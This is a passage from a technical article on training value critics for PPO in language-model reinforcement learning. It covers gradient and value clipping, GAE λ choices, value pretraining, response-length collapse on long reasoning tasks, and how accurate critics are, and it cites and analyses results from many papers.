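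None of these three works reports a sweep of the learning-rate ratio, so ratios of 2 to 10 have worked but may not be the best. An older paper on summaries, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), searched for both rates and found that their best values were highly correlated. It tuned the critic's rate first, with the policy held fixed, and then the policy's. This takes less compute than searching over pairs of rates, but a critic rate that suits a fixed policy may be too low to follow a changing one.

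### Gradients of a new value head

S3AC also reports some of the few direct measurements of a language-model critic's gradients. Shen and colleagues added a new value head to a 35-billion-parameter model and trained the critic on saved responses, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The head has 2,048 weights, but it accounted for more than 99% of the squared length of the gradient in the first ten updates.

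This follows from the two gradient formulas above. The head's gradient is the error times the hidden vector, whereas the gradient entering the rest of the network is the error times the head's weights, which start out small. If hidden entries have a typical size of 1 and head weights a typical size of 0.0005, the hidden vector has a length of about 45 and the weight vector about 0.02. The second gradient therefore starts about two thousand times smaller, though the layers below change it further as it passes through them.

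Shen and colleagues compared several sizes for the random initial weights. The loss in the table is half the squared error, so a critic that always predicted zero would have a loss of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of initial head weights | Loss, first 20 steps | Loss, last 20 steps | Steps clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| 1/2,049 (about 0.0005) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| 0.1/2,049 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
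| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |

With an initial standard deviation of 0.01, the critic's predictions were worse over the first 20 steps than a constant prediction of zero. The head's random weights produced large, meaningless predictions that training first had to remove. Smaller initial weights avoided this, but most of the difference had disappeared by the end of the 342 steps. A poor initialisation would therefore do the most harm in a run that updates the policy from the first step, because the early predictions then enter the advantages.

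The last column refers to gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold. The usual threshold for policies is 1. Shen and colleagues raise it to 10 for the critic, arguing that the head's large gradient otherwise causes the other layers' much smaller gradients to shrink too. If a gradient has length 14.5 and the head accounts for 99% of its squared length, the other layers' gradient has length 1.45. Clipping to 1 reduces that to 0.1, while clipping to 10 reduces it to 1.

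A separate 256-step experiment tested this, using the small initial weights throughout. Raising the clipping threshold from 1 to 10 cut the share of clipped steps from 99.7% to 12.5%. The final value loss was 0.20 at both thresholds and without clipping. Losses over the first 20 steps were also nearly identical, at 0.38, 0.38 and 0.39.

This result is evidence against the proposed mechanism, at least as a cause of poor fit. Clipping multiplies the gradients of the head and the other layers by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between them. An optimiser like Adam then removes most of that factor, just as it removes $c_1$. Clipping at 1 still changes how much each batch counts, because it gives batches with large errors about the same influence as the others, but this made no visible difference to the final loss here. A critic whose gradient exceeds the threshold on nearly every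 step may therefore still be learning normally.

The higher threshold could still matter during policy training, where gradient sizes may change more abruptly and a few extreme batches could disrupt the critic's learning. Shen and colleagues ran the comparison only before policy training, with two or three runs per setting, and measured only the critic's loss on its training data. The effect of $c_1$ also depends on whether a program clips the two networks' gradients separately. If it clips them by their combined norm, a large critic gradient shrinks the policy gradient as well, and $c_1$ regains some influence even without shared weights.

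### Value clipping

Value clipping limits the critic's predictions instead of its gradients. OpenAI's 2019 code has it, modelled on PPO's clipping of the policy, and PyTorch still includes it with a default limit of 0.2. As a formula, the loss for each token is

$$\max\Big((V - V^{\text{targ}})^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-0.2,\, V_{\text{old}}+0.2) - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big).$$

Suppose the old prediction was 0.4 and the target is 1. As the new prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss falls as usual. At 0.7, the ordinary squared error would be 0.09, but the clipped prediction is still 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. The loss is the larger of the two, 0.16, which no longer depends on the new prediction, so the gradient is zero. If other updates lower the prediction to 0.1, the ordinary error is larger and the full gradient moves the prediction back toward the target.

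The limit is meant to keep the critic from changing too much to fit one noisy batch, but it also slows the correction of large errors. The slowdown depends on the reward scale because 0.2 is an absolute limit. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is a fifth of the whole range. For the summary that began with a reward-model output of −4.87 and ended with a score of 0.65, moving the first prediction to that score would take about 28 batches, unless updates on other texts moved it further. During those batches the policy would train on badly wrong values.

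The same limit may have contributed to SAPO's poor results with unscaled targets. Liang and colleagues clip changes in the logit difference at 0.2, which is a fifth of the range when targets run from 0 to 1. If they kept that limit when the targets ran from 0 to 10, the critic needed at least ten times as many batches to cover the range.

No published ablation seems to isolate value clipping in a language model. S3AC and SAPO both use it, Yuan and colleagues' algorithm uses the plain squared error, and all three have strong reported results. Value clipping is therefore probably not essential, but the recipes differ in too many other ways to tell whether it helps.

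## Why did PPO collapse on long reasoning tasks?

A critic that starts out badly wrong can ruin a run before training has time to correct it. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues reported such a failure when using PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. The model had first learned from a few dozen examples to write a long chain of thought, trying out ideas and checking them before answering. An automatic checker scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The researchers used no KL penalty but otherwise kept the usual RLHF settings, with λ at 0.95 and a critic that began as a copy of a reward model.

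As soon as training started, the responses became much shorter and the scores on AIME problems fell. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, reports the same collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model that had no such preparation. After training with plain PPO, that model scored 5% on AIME 2024 and had stopped reasoning before it answered.

The check did not reward brevity, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that earlier tokens in a response tended to have higher advantages.

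### A critic that underrates unfinished text

A reward model tends to give unfinished responses low scores, as in the summary whose score rose from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the closing marker. A critic initialized from such a model therefore starts out predicting higher values later in the response, even if the policy's chance of success stays the same throughout.

Every step of this climb looks like progress. No reward arrives before the last token, so each TD error is simply the change in the prediction. If the critic's error starts far below zero and shrinks by $s$ per token until it reaches zero at the end, every TD error is too high by $s$. For a token with $n$ TD errors left, counting its own, the advantage is then too high by

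$$s\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{n-1}) = s\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

Far from the end of the response, the advantages are too high by about $s/(1-\lambda)$, where $s$ is the rise in the value predictions per token. At λ = 0.95, this is $20s$. If the predictions climb by 5 over 1,000 tokens, $s$ is 0.005 and the advantages are about 0.1 too high.

Yuan and colleagues write that the bias accumulates along the response, but at λ = 0.95 it accumulates only within GAE's short averaging window. If the value predictions rise by $s$ per token, the bias is $8s$ at ten tokens from the end and $18.5s$ at fifty, and it barely grows further back. If the advantages keep rising all the way back to the start of a response thousands of tokens long, the predictions must climb more steeply near the start.

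### From biased values to shorter responses

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes less. This inference is incomplete, because the policy chooses among possible next tokens, not between early and late ones, and a bias that all the possible next tokens share cancels like any baseline error.

The bias favours shorter responses if it is larger for tokens that bring the end closer, and the error formula implies that it is. For example, suppose the critic underrates a partial response by 2.5 when it is 500 tokens from its usual end, and this error shrinks steadily to zero by the end of the response, however soon the end comes.

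| What the next token leads to | Error in its advantage, λ = 0.95 | Error in its advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 more steps, as usual | +0.1 | +2.5 |
| An answer within 20 steps | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| The end of the response at once | +2.5 | +2.5 |

At λ = 1 the error is the same in every row and cancels. At λ = 0.95 it gives the policy a large bonus for ending its reasoning early. On hard problems, giving up lowers the expected reward only slightly. If the model solves 10% of them, its expected reward is −0.8, so a hasty wrong answer, with a reward of −1, has a true advantage of −0.2. Adding the error of +1.6 raises the estimate to +1.4, and PPO makes the hasty answer more likely.

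Loss averaging can add to the effect. The baseline PPO of Yue and colleagues averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over responses, so a token in a 500-token response counts twice as much as one in a 1,000-token response. If all advantages are too high, the update therefore reinforces tokens that lead to short responses more strongly. This second effect doesn't depend on λ.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, explain changes in length differently. They argue that with λ below 1, PPO favours longer responses when the final reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. They estimate that the final reward contributes about $R/(T(1-\lambda))$ to the average advantage, where $T$ is the response length and $R$ the last TD error, so a longer response makes a negative contribution smaller. If this were the only effect,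 the ByteDance model should have written longer responses, since it probably failed most of its problems at first.

Their formula also has an error term of up to $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where ε is the largest change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. They treat this term as small. For a critic copied from a reward model, it can exceed the reward's contribution, and does so whenever ε times the length is greater than the size of $R$. In the example above, the predictions climb by 5 in total, while the reward is 1 or −1.

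Their own experiment also points to value error. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The responses grew longer as the policy loss fell. An exact critic would have predicted −0.5 everywhere, and all advantages would have been zero. A critic whose predictions started near zero would have overestimated the return, which discourages ending the response. The same mechanism could therefore have lengthened responses in this experiment and shortened them at ByteDance.

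### The fading reward signal

The second cause Yuan and colleagues identify is in the critic's training. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward in a token's advantage shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the end of the response. At 100 tokens from the end, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006, and at 1,000 tokens it is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The critic's regression target is the old prediction plus this advantage, so it also contains almost none of the actual reward and consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. Adding the old prediction removes the baseline error from the target but leaves the bootstrap error. If the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, its target 100 tokens before the end still contains 99.4% of that error. The target also shifts whenever the critic changes, which can make training unstable.

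However, this only delays the signal. Once the predictions near the end are accurate, they become good targets for the tokens before them, and so on back through the response. If the critic fitted its targets exactly in each round, the correction would move back by about 1/(1−λ) tokens per round, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. Crossing a 4,000-token response would then take about 200 rounds. A real critic fits its targets only partly, which slows the correction, but it also generalizes to similar texts elsewhere, which can speed it up. In the ByteDance runs, the responses shortened long before 200 rounds.

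Training the critic on the observed return (λ = 1) avoids the delay. Yuan and colleagues point out that the usual objection to this, noise, comes from robotics and video games, where many rewards add up over an episode. Here the return is a single number, 1 or −1. They also argue that noisy targets harm a regression less than noisy advantages harm a policy update.

### Value pretraining and a separate λ

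VC-PPO, Yuan and colleagues' repaired version of PPO, addresses each cause with one change. The first is value pretraining, in which the critic learns to predict the observed returns of responses from a frozen policy before policy training starts. The loss first falls quickly, which they interpret as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards. It then falls more slowly as the critic learns which texts are more promising. The second change is to use separate values of λ, with 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy.

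The responses no longer collapsed after value pretraining. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces contains competitive programming problems.

| Method | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without a separate λ | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
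| GRPO | 35.8 | – | – |

The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher number comes from runs with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. With the same maximum response length, the improvement is from 5.6 to 41.9. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9, while the two were about equal on GPQA (48.8 and 49.4) and Codeforces (12.8 and 12.6). The gain over GRPO appeared only in mathematics, the subject of most of the training problems.

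Yuan and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining and compared the results after 100 steps of policy training.

| Value-pretraining steps | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 48.5 | 8.6 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 48.4 | 8.9 |

They suspect that the critic overfits after 100 steps. The evidence is weak, because the GPQA score barely changed between 100 and 150 steps and the Codeforces score improved slightly. The improvement from 50 to 100 steps is more convincing, since all three scores rose.

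In a further set of runs, the critic kept λ = 1 and the policy's λ varied.

| Policy λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The last row has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the version "without a separate λ" in the first table. That version may have used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, rather than 0.95. If so, the first table doesn't test the fading reward signal, because the critic learned from observed returns in both VC-PPO runs. The 12.5-point gain would then come from less noise in the policy's advantages.

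The ablations in VAPO partly fill this gap. Yue and colleagues made seven changes to PPO, reached 60% on AIME 2024, and then removed one change at a time. Without value pretraining, the score fell to 11% and the original collapse returned. Without a separate λ, it fell to 33%, which they attribute to the decay of the reward signal. These results are the clearest evidence for both explanations, though removing value pretraining had a much larger effect.

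The losses from removing each of the seven changes sum to 123 points, but the whole recipe gains only 55 over plain PPO. Several of the changes evidently help only when the others are in place, as one would expect if nothing else can help a run that has collapsed.

### Training with λ = 1 throughout

If bootstrapping on a bad critic causes the collapse, PPO without bootstrapping should not collapse even when the critic is bad. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, a reward of 1 or 0, and no KL penalty. The critic started as the base model with a random value head, and they describe no value pretraining.

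Training was stable at every size. The largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model DeepSeek trained from the same base with GRPO, and it needed a tenth of the training steps. So PPO can work even when the critic's initial predictions are meaningless. But when Hu and colleagues lowered λ to 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and the response length became unstable.

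DeepSeek found the same sensitivity to λ. The published version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and almost as well at λ = 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it doesn't require a second large model or a search for the right λ. DeepSeek also doubts that a critic can predict the outcome of long reasoning well, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

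These results seem to conflict with the table above, where λ = 1 was the worst setting for the policy. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues varied λ after value pretraining, when the critic's predictions were accurate enough for bootstrapping to help. Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic had no value pretraining, so a lower λ exposed the policy to much larger errors.

The amount of data per update may also matter. Open-Reasoner-Zero makes each policy update from 8,192 responses, so most of the noise at λ = 1 averages out. Fatemi and colleagues found λ = 1 noisy and slow and recommend a lower value, but they trained on 32 or 64 responses at a time (four or eight problems with eight responses each). Their theoretical argument against λ = 1 is weaker. They conclude that the effect of value errors grows in proportion to response length, but they assume that the predictions can drift by ε in the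 same direction at every token. At λ = 1, the error in an advantage is the error of one prediction, which can't exceed 2 at any response length if predictions stay between −1 and 1.

### Matching λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ below 1 has an averaging window of fixed size, while responses range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Yue and colleagues therefore make the policy's window proportional to the response length $l$. Setting the window, $1/(1-\lambda)$, equal to $\alpha l$ gives

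$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

VAPO sets α to 0.05, so the window covers 5% of the response. This makes λ 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. Removing the length-dependent λ from VAPO lowered its AIME score from 60% to 45%.

The rule makes the reward's weight at the first token nearly independent of length, at about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. For α = 0.05 that is only two parts in a billion, so early tokens still depend entirely on the critic. Later recipes keep the formula but choose a much larger α. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use α = 1.5, and so do Shen and colleagues in S3AC. The effect on a response of 10,000 tokens is very different:

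| Recipe | Policy λ | Averaging window (tokens) | Weight of the reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, default setting | 0.95 | 20 | practically 0 |
| Yue and colleagues, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.000000002 |
| Hou and colleagues; Shen and colleagues, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 15,000 | 0.51 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 1 | whole response | 1 |

With α = 1.5, the method is closer to λ = 1 than to the original VC-PPO. Two recipes that both use "length-adaptive GAE" can differ greatly in how much critic error reaches the policy.

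The rule also introduces a bias that a fixed λ doesn't have, because it depends on the response's length, which is known only when the response ends. Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Fatemi and colleagues measured an average of 11,519 tokens for wrong answers on a mathematics test and 3,518 for correct ones. With α = 0.05, the windows would be 576 and 176 tokens. A fall in value in a failed response therefore affects the advantages of more earlier tokens than a rise in a successful one, so even an exact critic's later TD errors no longer average zero once weighted by the rule. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists finding an optimal rule for adapting credit assignment as an open theoretical problem.

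VAPO reached 60% to 61% in three repeated runs without a crash, but an unmodified version quickly collapsed when Hou and colleagues tried it in asynchronous training. In that setup, the policy trains on responses as they arrive, and parts of them come from older versions of the policy. Standard GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed there too, after about 160 steps, so the outdated data are a more likely cause than the critic.

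### Bootstrapping at fewer points

Most tokens in a chain of thought are predictable and hardly change the prospects of success. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, argue that bootstrapping at every one of them adds more error than information. Their method, SAE, starts a new segment wherever the policy wrote a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2. Such surprising tokens often mark the beginning of a new step in the reasoning. The advantage then follows the usual recursion with a variable weight,

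$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t\,\hat{A}_{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is λ if the next token starts a new segment and 1 if it doesn't. Within a segment the TD errors add up in full, so the predictions in between cancel. The critic's errors enter only at the boundaries and through the baseline. If one token in twenty starts a segment, a λ of 0.95 has a window of about 400 tokens instead of 20.

Gong and colleagues derive a bound on the bias for segments of equal length $M$, assuming that the critic's error grows exponentially with the distance from the end, by a factor of $e$ every β tokens. As a share of the largest possible error at the first token, the bootstrapped part is at most

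$$\frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}.$$

For λ = 0.95 and β = 1,000, this is 98% with bootstrapping at every token, 71% with segments of 20 tokens and 32% with segments of 100. The full bound also includes the baseline error, which using segments doesn't reduce.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics problems and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, SAE averaged 40.98 over four test sets, compared with 38.89 for length-adaptive λ (with α = 0.2), 38.76 for λ = 1 and 38.08 for GRPO. All PPO versions started with a pretrained critic. The GRPO score comes from step 400, after which GRPO's performance declined, and the others come from step 600. SAE also beat GRPO and PPO with λ = 1 on models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science questions.

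The bound doesn't explain this gain, because it assumes equal segments, which didn't make learning more efficient in preliminary experiments. The benefit seems to depend on where the boundaries lie. The critic's estimate may add useful information at a surprising token, whereas a boundary after every hundredth token often falls in the middle of a calculation.

In the same comparison, λ = 1 with a pretrained critic and 4,096 responses per update was only 0.13 points behind length-adaptive λ, a much smaller gap than the 12-point loss that Yuan and colleagues reported.

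### How necessary is value pretraining?

Hou and colleagues call large-scale value pretraining essential and poor critic initialization a major bottleneck. They train on a single response per prompt, so they have no group average to use as a baseline, and the critic has to distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. Their recipe also updates the critic twice for every policy update. It was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

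The pretrained critic isn't public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the method without one in *Li²SAO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a critic that started as a copy of the policy and was trained for only ten steps before policy training began. At that point, the critic's explained variance was about −3. Explained variance is one minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the returns, so a perfect critic scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. A score of −3 means the variance of the errors was about four times that of the returns.

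The critic's explained variance reached zero by step 30, and the run didn't collapse, but it fell behind GRPO. Averaged over three years of AIME problems, it scored 9.9 points lower at step 100, 11.1 lower at step 200 and 1.7 lower at step 500. On problems where the model could also run Python code, the critic's explained variance started even lower, at about −5. There, the method trailed GRPO by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500.

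Bai and colleagues blame the untrained critic for the slow start. This explanation fits the timing well on tasks with code, where training accuracy was low from the beginning. It fits less well on plain mathematics, where training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when the critic already predicted better than a constant would. The early damage may have had a delayed effect, or the critic may still have been too weak to match a group average.

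Together with Open-Reasoner-Zero, this suggests that a poor initial critic doesn't cause a collapse by itself. The documented collapses involved both a short averaging window and a critic copied from a reward model, with errors biased toward finished text. Unsystematic errors seem to slow training instead.

### Which responses should the critic learn from first?

VC-PPO pretrains the critic on responses from the initial policy. Shen and colleagues found a weakness in this method when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the early responses can learn that a long response is almost certainly incorrect, and that prediction becomes badly wrong as the policy improves.

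They therefore pretrained the critic on responses from several policies of different strength, saved from earlier experiments. A value is defined for one policy, so in theory a critic trained on a mixture may be too optimistic about the weakest policy. In practice, the mixture gave the critic a higher explained variance and a lower loss early in policy training, and the policy improved faster. The difference between the critics shrank as the one pretrained without the mixture adapted to new responses. At step 1,600, the average over seven benchmarks was 80.78 with the mixed data and 79.86 without.

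The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the amounts of data differed too. The mixed set had 327,680 responses with 7.08 billion tokens, and the other had 65,536 responses with 0.74 billion. Some or all of the 0.92-point gain could come from having almost ten times as many tokens. A run with 7 billion tokens from the initial policy alone would separate the two explanations. Generating the mixed data also requires a stronger policy that has already been trained.

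The complete S3AC recipe did better than a modern version of GRPO at every size tested. Both methods sampled several responses per prompt in these runs.

| Model | Benchmarks | GRPO version | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 3 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 7 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 5 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

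Some of S3AC's gains may come from prompt selection rather than better advantages. In every run except the largest, S3AC also used the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. In a separate test on the 35-billion-parameter model, this selection raised the score from 79.04 to 80.49, so it may account for about a third of the 4.1-point gain. The largest model was trained without this selection and still gained 2.2 points, with improvements on all five benchmarks.

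With one response per prompt, S3AC reached 80.9 on the 35-billion-parameter model. The two critic-free methods in the comparison peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. On the smaller R1-Distill model, however, one of them outscored S3AC, 30.4 to 29.8.

Training and running the critic made each policy step take 27% to 40% longer than with the GRPO version. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods at step 1,200 on the 397-billion-parameter model, but GRPO could have made about 1,520 to 1,680 steps in the time the method with a critic took to make 1,200. They also did not systematically repeat the training runs with different random seeds, so the gains of one or two points on the small models could be partly due to chance.

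## How accurate are value heads, and what improves them?

The collapses on long reasoning tasks began with critics whose predictions were far from the true values. Measuring this error requires the true value of a partial response, and the response's own outcome is only one noisy sample of that value. Because a language model can continue from any text, the policy can finish the same partial response many times. The average reward of these continuations estimates $V^\pi(s_t)$ without a critic.

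If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is the share of continuations that succeed. With a true success rate $p$ and $K$ continuations, its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p$ = 0.5, this is 0.125 for 16 continuations and 0.031 for 256. The noise also adds $p(1-p)/K$ to a critic's measured squared error, up to 0.016 with 16 continuations, so even an exact critic would have a nonzero measured error.

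### Explained variance and its trap

Sampling so many continuations throughout a run is expensive, so most programs track explained variance instead:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)}{\text{Var}(G_t)}.$$

This needs only the responses PPO has already sampled. Some methods ignore the critic while its score is negative, which means it predicts worse than a constant would.

Even an exact critic can have an explained variance well below 1. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. At the first token, an exact critic predicts 0.9 or 0.1. These predictions have a variance of 0.16, while the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 0.64. No critic can do better from the prompt alone. A critic can also have a high explained variance despite errors. Adding 0.3 to all its predictions leaves the explained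 variance unchanged, because a constant doesn't change the variance of the residuals.

Explained variance is most misleading when computed against a bootstrapped target, which already contains the critic's own predictions. Suppose a critic predicts 0.8 for half of the problems and 0.2 for the rest, and never changes its prediction during a response, while the policy solves half of the problems in each group. At λ = 0.99, the target 500 tokens before the last one is the critic's old prediction plus 0.7% of the gap between the reward and that prediction. The critic's explained variance is above 0.999 against such targets but −0.36 against the actual rewards, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for every problem.

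In Qi and colleagues' λ = 0.99 stress test on 1,460 mathematics problems, the critic's explained variance against the bootstrapped target quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. When they instead trained the critic on the observed reward (the Monte Carlo target) and kept λ = 0.99 for the policy, training became faster and more stable, and scores on AIME 2025 improved. Shen and colleagues also train their critic on the observed return.

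### Value networks against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) reported early measurements in *VinePPO*, which first appeared in 2024, before the repairs for long reasoning tasks. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The critic was a separate network, and λ = 1 had worked best in their search over PPO settings. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations.

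A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of this estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while averages of nine fresh continuations were correct 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine samples can't fall within 0.05 of one half, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. Such high accuracy is therefore possible only if most partial responses were almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, which makes the test easier than it sounds. Even so, the critic at its best was wrong about a third of the time, and it often rated hopeless text as promising or the reverse.

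The critic was worse at ranking alternatives. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same text and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so little more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Its errors also grew towards the end of the response. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied text that followed.

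Yet the same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, computed here against the sampled values. The two findings are compatible because most of the variation in value is between problems. Suppose values have a standard deviation of 0.35 between problems and 0.05 between alternative next steps. A critic that learned only each problem's difficulty would have an explained variance of 0.98 but rank the next steps no better than chance.

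Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with value estimates from nine continuations sampled at every reasoning step. Each step's advantage was the change in estimated value from before the step to after it. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time, although each update took 583 seconds instead of 312. A 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time.

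The improvement comes from both more accurate values and the shorter horizon that accurate values make safe to use. PPO at λ = 1 subtracts the predicted value from the final outcome, so its advantage estimates include the noise of everything written later. The paper's method avoids that noise by subtracting one sampled value from the next. The paper attributes the improvement to better value estimates, as the only difference between the runs.

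### Critics that are flat within a response

If a critic's predictions reflect the problem but not the progress of the solution, they stay nearly the same throughout a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this value flattening. They took 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model in PPO training and estimated the true value at 19 points in each response by sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point. These estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

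With $v_t$ for the prediction, $q_t$ for the true value and bars for averages over the response, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1m\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2 = (\bar v-\bar q)^2 + \frac1m\sum_t\big[(v_t-\bar v)-(q_t-\bar q)\big]^2.$$

A value head's error has two parts, the error in a response's average value and the error in how the value changes within the response. During PPO training, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each response. At λ = 1, such a critic does little more than a group average would.

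Li and colleagues give two explanations. With λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$, so the critic's loss also splits:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions, but the average loss over all possible responses is still lowest when every prediction equals the true value. Within a single response, the loss makes the predictions more alike, and only other responses that begin the same way but continue differently counteract this. Beyond the first few hundred tokens a text is usually unique, so the critic has to learn how the predictions should differ by generalising from other texts.

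Their second explanation is that neighbouring positions share almost all of their text, so the hidden vectors and gradients at those positions are nearly the same. Training on a 4,000-token response therefore pushes thousands of predictions in almost the same direction.

Their remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, with a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. Its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions. Those are the positions the method trains on, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller. The policy also improved, as these average scores (in percent) show:

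| Policy | Tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | Other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | Mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | Other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The ablations only partly support the explanations. Training rewards were highest with three to eight positions and fell back towards those of ordinary PPO with 16 or 64, as the explanations predict. But three positions chosen at random gave a mathematics score of 36.6 on the smaller model, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random positions in a long response are usually hundreds of tokens apart and reduce the variance penalty as much as fixed ones do, so something else must make the fixed positions work. Covering the end of the response may be the reason, since adding a position at 95% raised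 the score from 44.1 to 45.6 and nearly eliminated repetitive text.

### Does a larger critic predict better?

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics are more accurate. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy, so the values to be learned stayed fixed, and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the observed rewards. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size, then repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. To test the critics, they cut responses to 1,024 mathematics problems into 14,190 partial responses and sampled 16 continuations from each.

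The critics' average error was about the same at every size, although the largest critic had more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. The error also varied sharply between seeds at every size.

In a second test, Shan and colleagues measured how well critics rank continuations. They sampled up to eight candidate continuations of the same text, estimated the value of each from 32 completions, and checked how often a critic chose the best. The last column shows results for a critic that writes out its reasoning before it predicts.

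| Candidates | Guessing | Scalar critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The scalar critic, the usual kind with a value head, beats guessing but picks the wrong one of two candidates about 40% of the time. Some of these errors come from sampling noise in the estimates used to score it. An estimate from 32 completions has a standard error of up to 0.09, and two short continuations often differ in value by less than that, so noise sometimes decides which one counts as best, and even an exact critic would score below 100%.

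### The complexity argument

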